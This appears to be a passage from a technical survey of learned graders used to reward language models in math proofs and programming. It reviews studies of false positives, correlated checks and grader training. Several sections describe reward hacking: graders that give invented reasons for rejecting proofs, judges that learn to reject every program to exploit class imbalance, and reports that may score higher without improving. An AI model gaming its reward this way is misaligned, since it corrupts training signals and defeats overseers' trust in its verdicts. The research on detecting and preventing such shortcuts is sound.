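Answers to the hard problems also slightly influenced runs that were meant to do without them, because the researchers chose when to stop training by measuring accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels. A developer without any answers to the hard problems couldn't do this.

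### The same test on programs

In a smaller experiment on code, the policies' success rates were closer to zero. Sun and colleagues used APPS, a set of programming problems divided into introductory, interview and competition levels. They trained policies and outcome models on introductory problems only, then used the outcome models to choose among 16 programs for each test problem. A program counted as correct if it passed every test. The policies were two sizes of Code Llama, and the experiment did not use reinforcement learning.

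| Policy | Test problems | One sampled program correct | Grader's choice of 16 correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 300 interview | 1.6% | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 7B | 100 competition | 0.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 34B | 300 interview | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| 34B | 100 competition | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

On interview problems, the 7B policy had an initial pass rate of 1.6%, far lower than in the mathematics experiment. The grader raised it to 5.0%. When the 16 programs included a correct one, the grader picked a correct one 54% of the time, compared with about 17% for a random choice. The 34B grader picked a correct program in 58% of such cases, compared with 29% for a random choice.

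The competition results cover too few problems to support strong conclusions. The grader chose a correct program for three of the six problems that the 7B policy could solve in 16 tries, and for three of the eight that the 34B policy could solve. This suggests that a grader with no training on hard problems can sometimes find a rare success. However, the grader only had to rank a correct program above 15 others, and finding one success in a thousand attempts would require ranking it above 999.

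### Graders that solve the problem themselves

Sun and colleagues trained their graders, but many developers instead prompt a general language model to read a solution, reason about it and give a verdict. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied how such graders behave as problems get harder. Fourteen open models and GPT-4o each wrote 64 solutions to every problem and graded samples of the solutions from all 15 models. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts, and all had known answers. The study divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, which it measured by the average pass rate across the 15 models.

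In all three subjects, the share of correct solutions that the graders accepted (the true positive rate) fell steadily from the easiest group of problems to the hardest. The share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no consistent trend. The pattern held with other prompts and, in mathematics, with a 235-billion-parameter grader.

Graders often work out their own answer and compare it with the solution's. On harder problems their own answer is more often wrong, which is one reason they reject more correct solutions. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The 15 models solved it 7.5% of the time on average. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, acting as grader,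 got 1/5 and rejected the solution.

A simple calculation shows where this habit leads. Suppose a grader only solves the problem and accepts answers that match its own. Let s be its chance of solving the problem, and m the chance that its own wrong answer matches the policy's wrong answer when both are wrong. Then

true positive rate = s

false positive rate = (1 − s) · m

If the grader is no better at the task than a policy with a pass rate of 0.1%, it accepts one correct solution in a thousand, so only one attempt in a million is both correct and accepted. Such a grader can't help a policy learn anything that the grader can't already do.

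The problem can be worse on multiple-choice questions. If there are three options and the grader never picks the right one, s is 0 and m is 1/2, so the grader rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues give this explanation for why graders did worse than random guessing on hard text-reasoning problems. Reinforcement learning with this reward would push the policy away from the right answer. In open-ended mathematics, m is usually much smaller because there are so many possible wrong answers, and the usual problem is that correct work goes unrewarded.

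Actual graders do better than this calculation suggests, because reading a correct solution can help them see that it is correct. On problems that every model had solved at least once, true positive rates were mostly above 70%. But on hard mathematics, a grader that could solve more of the problems was little better at grading them. Among problems with an average pass rate between 20% and 30%, one grader could solve about 60% and another about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong solutions) of about 70%.

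Zhou and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Both were versions of Qwen3. As with the ordinary models, their true positive rate was lower on harder problems. They also caught a smaller share of errors on harder problems, so their false positive rate was higher, which wasn't consistently the case for the ordinary models.

The study counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right, whatever the reasoning, so a grader that rejects a lucky guess is marked as making an error. Lucky guesses probably make up a larger share of correct solutions on hard problems, especially multiple-choice ones. Part of the fall in the true positive rate may therefore come from graders rejecting right answers reached by bad reasoning.

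### How the policy's strength affects the grader

The false positive rate depended mainly on which model wrote the solution. Qwen2.5-72B, grading mathematics, accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong models often make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. In their example, the models had to find the chance that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum. Llama listed the cases correctly but then counted an odd sum as even, and the grader caught the error. GPT-4o's only mistake was to omit the case where both numbers are 2. The same grader accepted that solution, though it had worked out the right answer when grading Llama's.

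A policy that almost never succeeds is weak relative to its task, so its errors may be among the easier ones to catch. But even a false positive rate of 32% is far too high when successes are rare. If the pass rate were 0.1% and the grader accepted 90% of correct solutions, only about 0.3% of the solutions it accepted would be correct. At a false positive rate of 83%, that share would be 0.11%, almost the same as the 0.1% from picking attempts at random.

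This also explains why graders hardly helped on the hardest problems. Zhou and colleagues kept only the solutions that a grader accepted and measured how much the share of correct ones rose. On hard problems, that share rose by at most ten percentage points, whether the grader was GPT-4o or a small 7B model. Suppose the pass rate is 2% and a grader accepts 70% of correct solutions and 32% of wrong ones. Only 4.3% of the solutions it accepts are then correct.

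### Checking proofs step by step

A grader can compare a final answer with its own, but usually can't check a proof that way. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended argument. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of them. They counted a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked enough support or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step.

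Weak graders accepted nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of correct steps and 90% of wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest open process reward model on an older test with easier problems, accepted 78% of wrong steps here. Its score for finding the first error, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, fell from 78.3 on the older test to 37.3 on these olympiad proofs.

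Pandit and colleagues also derived a verdict on each whole solution, which passes only if the grader accepts every step. The last column of this table applies the measured error rates to a pass rate of 0.1%:

| Grader | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Precision in the test (21% correct) | Precision at a 0.1% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 6% | 78% | 1.3% |
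| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 9% | 69% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 20% | 54% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 41% | 39% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 84% | 24% | 0.1% |

Even GPT-5, the best grader in the test, accepted about one wrong solution in sixteen. At this pass rate, that is about seventy times too high for half of the accepted solutions to be correct. Stronger models have appeared since, and their error rates are presumably lower.

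Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its combined score for judging steps from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort verdicts from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, made almost no difference, probably because the verdicts shared many errors, as verdicts from different graders often do.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing one. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own solutions. On nearly every problem, the models judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right when solving it.

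A model can pass this test and still miss most of the wrong steps. If a grader accepts every step, the share of steps it judges correctly equals the share that are correct. To do better than that, a model only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Llama-3.3-70B, which caught one wrong step in ten, judged about 61% of all the steps correctly, while accepting everything would have scored 58%. The comparison shows that the three models catch some of their own errors, but not that they can recognise a correct proof that they couldn't have written.

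*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) finds that language models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, which include multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. They accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and they tend to miss a small error in a solution that is otherwise right. Giving them explicit criteria for judging improved their accuracy.

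The two conclusions are compatible because they are based on different measurements. On a problem that a model usually solves, finding one subtle error in someone else's solution can be harder than finding the answer. Writing a long olympiad proof without a mistake is so hard that judging single steps looks easy by comparison. A policy that almost never succeeds is closer to the olympiad case, but in that case a grader that accepts every step can look competent.

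Hard problems made graders too strict in one study, while weak graders were far too lenient in another, and the type of task also helps to explain the difference. A grader that gets a short-answer problem wrong will reject correct work. A grader that can't follow a proof has no answer of its own to compare, and it tends to accept steps that look reasonable. The solutions in *Hard2Verify* also came from strong models, whose errors Zhou and colleagues had found hardest to catch.

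Sun and colleagues trained a grader on easy problems and then used it on hard ones, but neither of the other two studies tested this. Their grader also had an easier task, because reranking needs only relative scores. In the robot problem, it only had to give right solutions higher scores on average, not identify whether any particular solution was right. That is enough to improve a vote among hundreds of answers when many are correct, but not to pick out one correct answer among a thousand wrong ones.

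If reinforcement learning works, the policy's remaining errors become harder for the grader to catch. The grader's false positive rate may therefore be higher later in training than it was on the base policy's attempts, which is one reason to retrain the grader as the policy improves.

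## Proof graders that are retrained as the prover improves

A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but not one written in ordinary mathematical prose. Rewarding prose proofs therefore requires a learned grader, which has to keep up as the errors of the prover (the policy that writes the proofs) get subtler. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from DeepSeek that alternates between training the grader and training the prover.

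The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiads and problems that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the first proofs. These tended to be short and faulty, so the researchers had the model revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound overall logic but small errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or gap.

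The paper doesn't report how many of the sampled proofs earned each score, so the initial pass rate is unknown. It was probably well above zero, since the model already had extensive training in mathematical reasoning and could revise its proofs. The case is therefore better evidence about how to keep a grader useful for a capable prover than about how to train a prover that starts with almost no successes.

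### A grader that invents errors

The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists the errors it finds and gives a score s′. Shao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s is the mathematicians' score and R_format is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise. A grader that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof earns half the reward.

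This formula does not use the list of errors. If a proof deserves 0, a grader that gives it 0 because of an invented error gets the same reward as one that finds the actual mistake. This shortcut earns the most reward when nearly all proofs deserve 0, because a grader can then reject every proof with invented objections and still get almost the full reward.

To close this loophole, the researchers added *meta-verification*, in which a second grader checks the first one's report. Mathematicians scored a set of reports for whether the errors were real and justified the verdict, and the second grader learned to predict those scores. Its score, R_meta, then became a third factor in the first grader's reward:

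R_V = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta

A correct verdict with an imaginary reason now gets no reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. But the second grader measured the rise in quality, and its scores had also been the training reward, so some of the gain may come from reports that score higher without being better. Meta-verification also doesn't fix the imbalance between valid and flawed proofs, because a grader that finds a real error in every flawed proof loses little reward by rejecting the rare valid one.

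Even strong models often give invented or incomplete reasons for rejecting a proof. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had frontier models grade 888 proofs in university-level mathematics. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it both rejected the proof and gave an explanation that matched the experts' in only 55.1% of cases. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore lacked an adequate reason.

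Kong and colleagues also trained their own grader and tested whether rewarding its explanations improves its verdicts. The grader caught 67.3% of the invalid proofs in a held-out test when it was rewarded only for its verdicts, and 72.1% when it was also rewarded for its explanations. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs. Their second grader, which scored the explanations, also had an easier task than DeepSeek's because it could compare each explanation with one written by an expert.

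### Rewarding the prover for admitting errors

When Shao and colleagues asked a prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the prover's reward:

R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z)

R_Y is the grader's score for the proof. R_Z is (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta, where s′ is now the score that the prover gives itself, s is the grader's score, and R_meta is the quality of the self-assessment. If the format is right and the self-assessment gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

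| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover does best by finding and repairing its mistakes before it answers. If it can't repair them, it should admit them.

The extra term also changes what happens when every proof in a group fails. If half the attempts admit failure and half claim success, the first half get a reward of 0.24 and the rest get 0, so the gradient is no longer zero. But this update trains the prover to admit failure and only indirectly helps it find a proof. A prover that never succeeds could settle at a reward of 0.24 by admitting failure every time. The half marks for nearly correct proofs are more useful here, since they can reward progress on the proof.

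### Labelling new proofs without people

As the prover improved, it made errors that the grader often missed in a single reading. The researchers wanted to retrain the grader on such proofs, but mathematicians needed more and more time to label them. They built an automatic procedure:

1. The grader reads each proof n times, independently.
2. If a reading reports an error, the model runs m further checks on that report. The report counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
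3. The procedure takes the lowest score that any reading gave. If at least k of the readings with that score are valid, it becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reading turns up a confirmed error, the label is 1.
5. In the remaining cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The procedure works because checking a reported error is easier than finding one. Suppose the grader catches a certain flaw in 10% of its readings. Over 32 readings, it has a 97% chance of catching the flaw at least once, and the further checks can then confirm it. Training on the resulting label teaches the grader to catch flaws in one reading that previously took many.

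In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human annotators entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure. The fourth step is the weak point. If every reading misses a flaw, the procedure labels the proof valid, and the next grader learns to accept that kind of flaw.

### Contest results and their judges

Human experts judged the best-known results, but the system's own grader judged two of the tests:

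| Test | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Human experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, part of a fifth | Human experts |
| Putnam 2024, a North American contest for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points | Human experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's olympiad system on the easier half, competitive on the harder half | Human experts |
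| 91 in-house problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own grader, by a majority of 8 readings |
| 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO | Scores rose with more rounds of revision | Its own grader, by a majority of 32 readings |

The last two results are weaker evidence. DeepSeek's prover had been trained to satisfy earlier versions of this grader and GPT-5 had not, so the comparison on the in-house problems may favour the prover.

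The contest results also required a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. The best human score on the same Putnam was 90, and the model lost its two points to minor errors on a single problem. According to Shao and colleagues, every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs. On these contests, at least, passing every check was a good sign that a proof was correct.

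### Accepting a proof only if every check passes

Requiring a proof to pass every check can make a mediocre grader very strict. If each check catches a flaw half the time, and the checks are independent, a flawed proof passes n of them with probability 0.5^n. With eight checks, 0.4% of flawed proofs get through. The same rule also rejects some valid proofs. If a valid proof passes each check 95% of the time, it passes all eight with probability 0.95^8, or 66%.

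When successes are rare, the gain in precision from repeated checks is worth losing a third of the valid proofs. At a pass rate of 0.1%, precision rises from 0.2% with one check to 14.5% with eight and 97% with sixteen. With DeepSeek's 64 checks, however, only 4% of valid proofs would survive. For half to survive, a valid proof would have to pass each check about 99% of the time.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the rule by itself on 300 human-graded olympiad solutions. Rejecting a proof if any check objected worked better the more checks they ran. Taking a majority vote over the same number of checks made almost no difference, as Pandit and colleagues had also found. When a flaw is hard to spot, only a minority of checks catch it, so a majority vote discards their finding.

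The best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. With GPT-5-mini as the grader and up to seven checks, the share of flawed proofs caught rose from about 68% to 84%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

Part of that fall may come from mistakes in the human grades. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had marked valid but GPT-5 had rejected under the rule. Nine had a serious error, nine had a small one, and only two of the objections were nonsense. For a much weaker grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 out of 20 objections were nonsense. Any single check can reject a proof under the rule, so it suits graders that rarely object without a reason.

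### Checks that share a blind spot

The calculation above assumes independent checks, but repeated readings by one model tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 5% of flawed proofs contain an error that no check ever catches, while the checks catch every other flaw half the time. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the precision is then:

| Checks that must all pass | Valid proofs accepted | Precision, independent checks | Precision, 5% blind spot |
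|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 66% | 14.5% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 44% | 97% | 0.9% |
| 64 | 4% | Almost 100% | 0.08% |

After the first few checks, almost all remaining flawed proofs are in the grader's blind spot. Further checks can't remove these, but they still reject valid proofs, so precision falls. At 64 checks, precision is below the 0.1% that accepting proofs at random would give.

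*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a general theory in which each flawed answer has its own probability α of passing a check. The share of flawed answers that pass k checks is the average of α^k. This is larger than the kth power of the average α, because the flawed answers that pass early checks tend to be the ones most likely to pass later checks. In one example, half of all answers are wrong, a check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If ten checks were independent, about six accepted answers in a million would be wrong. With the correlation, 1.8% are wrong, which is roughly 3,000 times as many.

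If a share b of flawed answers always passes, and valid answers always pass too, then no number of checks can raise the precision above

p / (p + (1 − p) · b)

With a pass rate of 0.1% and a blind spot covering 5% of flawed proofs, precision can be at most 2%. Reaching 50% would require a blind spot of no more than about 0.1% of flawed proofs. Han recommends adding checks that fail in different ways, such as another family of models or another source of evidence, rather than repeating the same check.

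Measurements on proofs suggest that the overlap is large. The trained grader of Kong and colleagues rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 81.4% of valid ones with a single check. When they required a proof to pass eight checks, it rejected 85.0% and accepted 79.4%. Eight independent checks with the same error rates would have rejected almost every invalid proof and accepted only 19% of the valid ones, so the eight verdicts on each proof must have been nearly identical. If only 0.1% of the prover's proofs were valid, the extra seven checks would raise the share of accepted proofs that are valid only from 0.35% to 0.53%.

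*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested graders on 21 proofs in three separate trials, and the three baseline graders accepted some of the same invalid proofs every time. The risk of accepting a wrong proof grows when the prover and the grader are the same model. *QED* (2026), a system for open research problems, first used one model for both jobs in separate sessions, and that model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites cases in which repeated revision ended in a wrong proof that both the solver and the grader judged essentially correct.

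DeepSeek's design is vulnerable to this problem because, in each round, the prover starts as a copy of the grader, and the next grader starts from a model that combines proving and grading skills. If the prover and grader miss the same kind of error, reinforcement learning rewards proofs that contain it, and the automatic labels mark those proofs as valid. The experts' verdicts on the contest proofs suggest that few such errors went unnoticed on those problems, but they don't show how many did on the training problems, where the prover had far more opportunities to find errors the grader misses.

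### Where the valid proofs come from

A grader also needs valid proofs to learn from, and there are few for difficult problems. Kong and colleagues collected about 2,000 expert labels, mainly for proofs on which repeated verdicts disagreed, and most of these proofs were invalid. Adding the labels to the training data made the grader more likely to reject both valid and invalid proofs. The share of invalid proofs it caught rose from 72.1% to 79.8%, but the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 66.1% to 56.8%.

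They restored the balance by having the models that wrote the flawed proofs revise them using the experts' corrections. Strong graders, including GPT-5.5, checked the revisions, yielding about 1,200 more valid proofs. With these in the training data, acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%, while the share of invalid proofs caught fell only to 77.0%. This is a form of seeding. Its advantage is that each repaired proof resembles a failed one, so the grader can't tell them apart by style.

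Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, relied on existing solutions instead. Their training set has 20,904 proofs, of which 13,901 count as valid. Nearly three-quarters of the valid proofs are official solutions to competition problems or known solutions reworded by a language model. To get flawed proofs that look convincing, they hid key steps in known proofs and had models fill them in. Using existing solutions largely removes the shortage of valid proofs, but it works only for problems that someone has already solved.

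To label proofs written by language models, researchers in one study collected five verdicts from three models and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They then grouped the proofs by problem source, writing method and model, and audited samples by hand. Of 30 groups, 12 failed the audit, although every label in them was unanimous. Human judges agreed with 94.3% of the labels in the 18 groups that passed. The failures are further evidence of shared blind spots, this time across models from three companies. Requiring unanimity also removes the proofs on which graders disagree, which are the ones DeepSeek's procedure puts the most effort into labeling.

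The training raised a 32-billion-parameter grader's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 human-labeled proofs. An 8-billion-parameter version reached 76.8% but still accepted about 43% of the invalid proofs. Early in training, the graders tended to accept proofs in a few words, while rejections took longer because they had to locate an error. GRPO normally averages over the length of each response, which gives each word of a short response more weight, so it reinforced this habit whenever a hasty acceptance happened to be right. Yang and colleagues reduced the effect with a compromise between two ways of weighting responses. They used their graders to choose among finished proofs, not to train a prover.

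### Provers trained against a fixed grader

Two later projects did use reinforcement learning with a proof grader, but neither retrained the grader. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) first trained a 4-billion-parameter prover to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-OSS-20B marking each proof out of seven according to a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for the problem. Partial marks can distinguish between failed proofs, so a group of proofs is less likely to all get the same reward.

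The researchers also avoided the zero-reward barrier by removing every problem that the base model failed on every attempt. They removed the very easy problems too. Of the remaining problems, only 2% to 3% had no successful attempt in a group of 16.

Reinforcement learning raised the average mark from 33.3% to 44.9% on ProofBench, a set of proof problems, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on IMO-ProofBench, which is within the variation between runs. Gemini 3 Pro graded both tests, so the ProofBench gain doesn't depend on the training grader's marks. An experienced human evaluator reviewed a sample of proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking, though the automatic marks were occasionally a little generous. On one IMO problem, the evaluator rejected a long calculation that Gemini had marked much more favourably.

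In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2 as the fixed grader for a prover with 30 billion parameters. This prover started closer to zero, with an average score of 6.2% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench. Imitating a stronger model's solutions raised the score to 14.8%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raised it to 25.2%. The researchers then trained the prover with the proof grader for 104 steps, which raised the score to 38.1%. They therefore never used the grader to train the original policy, and they had again removed problems that were too hard.

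The final stage also trained the prover to repair its failed proofs and trained it repeatedly on rare successes, so the last gain can't be attributed to the grader alone. If the grader accepted exactly one of eight proofs of a problem, the system stored that proof and used it again later. Li and colleagues argue that this is safer with a proof grader than with a check of the final answer, because a lucky answer with bad reasoning should no longer count. But when valid proofs are rare, most of the proofs that even a fairly accurate grader accepts can be invalid, and reusing an invalid proof would train the prover on the same mistake again.

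To prevent simpler tricks, the system replaced malformed or highly repetitive responses with a placeholder before the grader saw them. Using a long search with repeated revision, the prover later earned full marks from human experts on five of the six problems at both the 2025 IMO and the 2026 US olympiad. A fixed grader was therefore good enough for a short run that began with a fairly capable prover. Other researchers compared fixed and retrained graders on Atari games, but neither these projects nor DeepSeek did so on proofs, so their results don't show how much retraining itself helps.

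## Code judges trained mostly on failed programs

Programs are easier to label than prose proofs because anyone with a complete test suite can check them by running them. A learned grader is still useful where tests are missing or access to them is limited. Programming contests, for example, limit how often an entrant may submit, and the official judge usually returns only a verdict or a score. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called Arbiter to predict that verdict. Arbiter reads the problem and one program, runs tests it selects in a sandbox, and accepts or rejects the program.

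The training set contained 20,000 programs written by language models for 6,145 problems. Only 3,000 (15%) had passed every official test. Another 7,950 had scored between 76 and 99 out of 100, so many of the failures were near misses. The researchers chose these proportions, so 15% isn't the pass rate of any policy. Success can be much rarer than that, but 15% was still low enough to cause problems.

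### Why rejecting everything pays

In a trial run, the judge earned a reward only for a correct verdict. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on a validation set of 400 programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The judge also tested less. Its average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of judgments made without tools rose from 45% to above 70%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in training, where a judge can be right on 85% of the programs by rejecting all of them without examining any.

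The shortcut gets more attractive as successes get rarer. A judge that really examines programs has an accuracy of

p · TPR + (1 − p) · (1 − FPR)

where p is now the share of correct programs in the training set. Rejecting everything has an accuracy of 1 − p. Subtracting one from the other, examining programs earns more only if

p · TPR > (1 − p) · FPR

This is the same as the earlier condition for a precision above 50%. A judge that accepts 80% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones has an accuracy of 88.5% when 15% of the programs are correct, slightly more than the 85% for rejecting everything. When 5% are correct, its accuracy is 89.5% against 95%, so training now favours rejecting everything. At 0.1%, its accuracy is 90% against 99.9%, and it would need a false positive rate below 0.08% to do better than rejecting everything.

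Once a judge has adopted the shortcut, GRPO cannot undo it. Each group contains several judgments of the same program, and if all of them are rejections, the gradient is zero, as it is for a policy that always fails. *RL Tango* (2025) describes the same collapse in a mathematics grader trained alongside its solver. The collapse happens early in training, when most of the solver's answers are wrong.

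When successes are rare, training also offers few chances to correct the habit. Deng and colleagues used 128 programs per update, about 19 of which are correct at a 15% success rate. At a 0.1% success rate, a correct program would appear about once every eight updates.

### Paying for an input that breaks the program

Deng and colleagues removed most of the reward for a bare rejection. To reject a program, the judge must also submit a short script that prints a test input. An external system checks that the input is legal under the problem's rules, then runs both the program and a reference solution on it. For a program that deserves rejection, the reward builds up as follows:

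| What the judge achieves | Reward added |
|---|---|
| Rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Submits a script that runs | 0.05 |
| Script prints a legal input | 0.10 |
| Input makes the program fail | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Correctly accepting a program earns the full 1.00. If the judge rejected everything and attached an arbitrary legal input that broke nothing, it would now average about 0.17 on the training set, compared with 0.85 under the old reward. (Programs that don't compile are an exception, since no input is needed to show that they fail.)

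The trained judge found a breaking input for 62.7% of the faulty programs in two benchmarks, up from 40.6% for the same model with the same tools before training. One of the benchmarks, USACO-Judge, also contains correct programs (a third of its 900 entries), and average verdict accuracy there rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. The researchers didn't test the verdict-only judge on these benchmarks, so the figures measure the effect of training with the new reward but not how much of that effect comes from rewarding evidence.

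The judge's breaking inputs also seem to come from diagnosing the bugs correctly. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of its written diagnoses. Among programs that compiled, the judge's input broke the program in 71.6% of cases where the diagnosis was correct and in 10.3% of cases where it was wrong or empty.

The method works for failures because a single legal input can prove that a program is wrong, even if the program passed the official tests. One program had full marks on a contest problem about cows playing a version of rock, paper, scissors, but it contained a loop whose running time grew with the square of the size of the largest group of identical cows. The judge put all 200,000 cows in one group, which required 40 billion iterations, and the program ran out of time.

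No single input can prove that a program is correct. A failed search for a bug is evidence of correctness, and it is stronger the more often the search finds bugs that exist. On the harder half of USACO-Judge, drawn from the upper contest divisions, Arbiter broke 79.4% of the faulty programs. If a third of all programs are correct, one that passes such a search has about a 71% chance of being correct. If only 0.1% are correct, passing raises the chance to just 0.5%. At that rate, reaching 50% would require a search that breaks 99.9% of faulty programs.

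A judge can also get better at finding failures while getting worse at recognising successes. In one long run, the share of faulty programs that the judge broke rose only from 59.8% to 60.9% over 100 steps, while its verdict accuracy fell from 74.8% to 57.8%. Some of that drop came from judgments that timed out as the responses grew longer.

The remedy also needs a reference solution for every training problem, so someone must have solved each one already. The judge does not take that solution as input and can work on new problems once trained.

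### Charging for false acceptances

A judge that can't find a bug has a reason to accept the program, because accepting requires no evidence. Suppose the judge considers the program correct with probability q and has a legal input that doesn't make it fail. Accepting earns q on average. Rejecting earns 0.20 if the program is faulty and, we assume, nothing if it is correct, for an average of 0.20 · (1 − q). Accepting therefore earns more on average whenever q is above 1/6.

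Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each false acceptance. In the same calculation, this raises the break-even point from 17% to 41%. They compared two judges after 80 steps of training on the 630 harder programs in USACO-Judge. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Penalty | Correct programs accepted (of 210) | Wrong programs accepted (of 420) | Precision | Share of correct programs accepted |
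|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | 46 | 77.78% | 76.67% |
| 0.5 | 132 | 31 | 80.98% | 62.86% |

The penalty prevented 15 false acceptances but also made the judge reject 29 correct programs it would otherwise have accepted. Deng and colleagues left it out of the final judge because rejecting a correct program can throw away the only solution. Neither setting is adequate when successes are very rare. If the pass rate were 0.1% and these error rates held, only 0.7% of accepted programs would be correct without the penalty and 0.85% with it.

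The researchers used Arbiter to select and repair programs, not to train a policy. Selection worked well when correct programs were fairly common. On OJBench, a set of contest problems, a 30-billion-parameter solver was right 28.9% of the time. With 64 programs per problem and eight judgments of each, selection raised this to 46.3%, close to the 50.0% a perfect judge would reach. As in mathematics, stronger policies made errors that were harder to catch. Across two benchmarks, Arbiter accepted 3.6% of this solver's wrong programs and 6.3% of the wrong programs from a 235-billion-parameter solver.

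### Whether to discard the extra failures

A simpler response to the imbalance is to train on equal numbers of successes and failures. Yang, Guo and colleagues did this in *Critique to Verify* (2025) for a mathematics grader that writes a critique of a solution and ends with "True" or "False". When about 75% of the solutions were wrong, reinforcement learning soon pushed the grader towards answering "False" to everything. Sampling right and wrong solutions equally stopped this. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), on a grader for scientific answers, also recommends balancing, so that the grader can't just learn which verdict is more common.

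In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect spam in one task and dishonest answers in another, with only a few examples of either. They compared training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with training on the few positives and all the negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty.

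They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. With 1 to 10 positives, keeping the extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on honesty.

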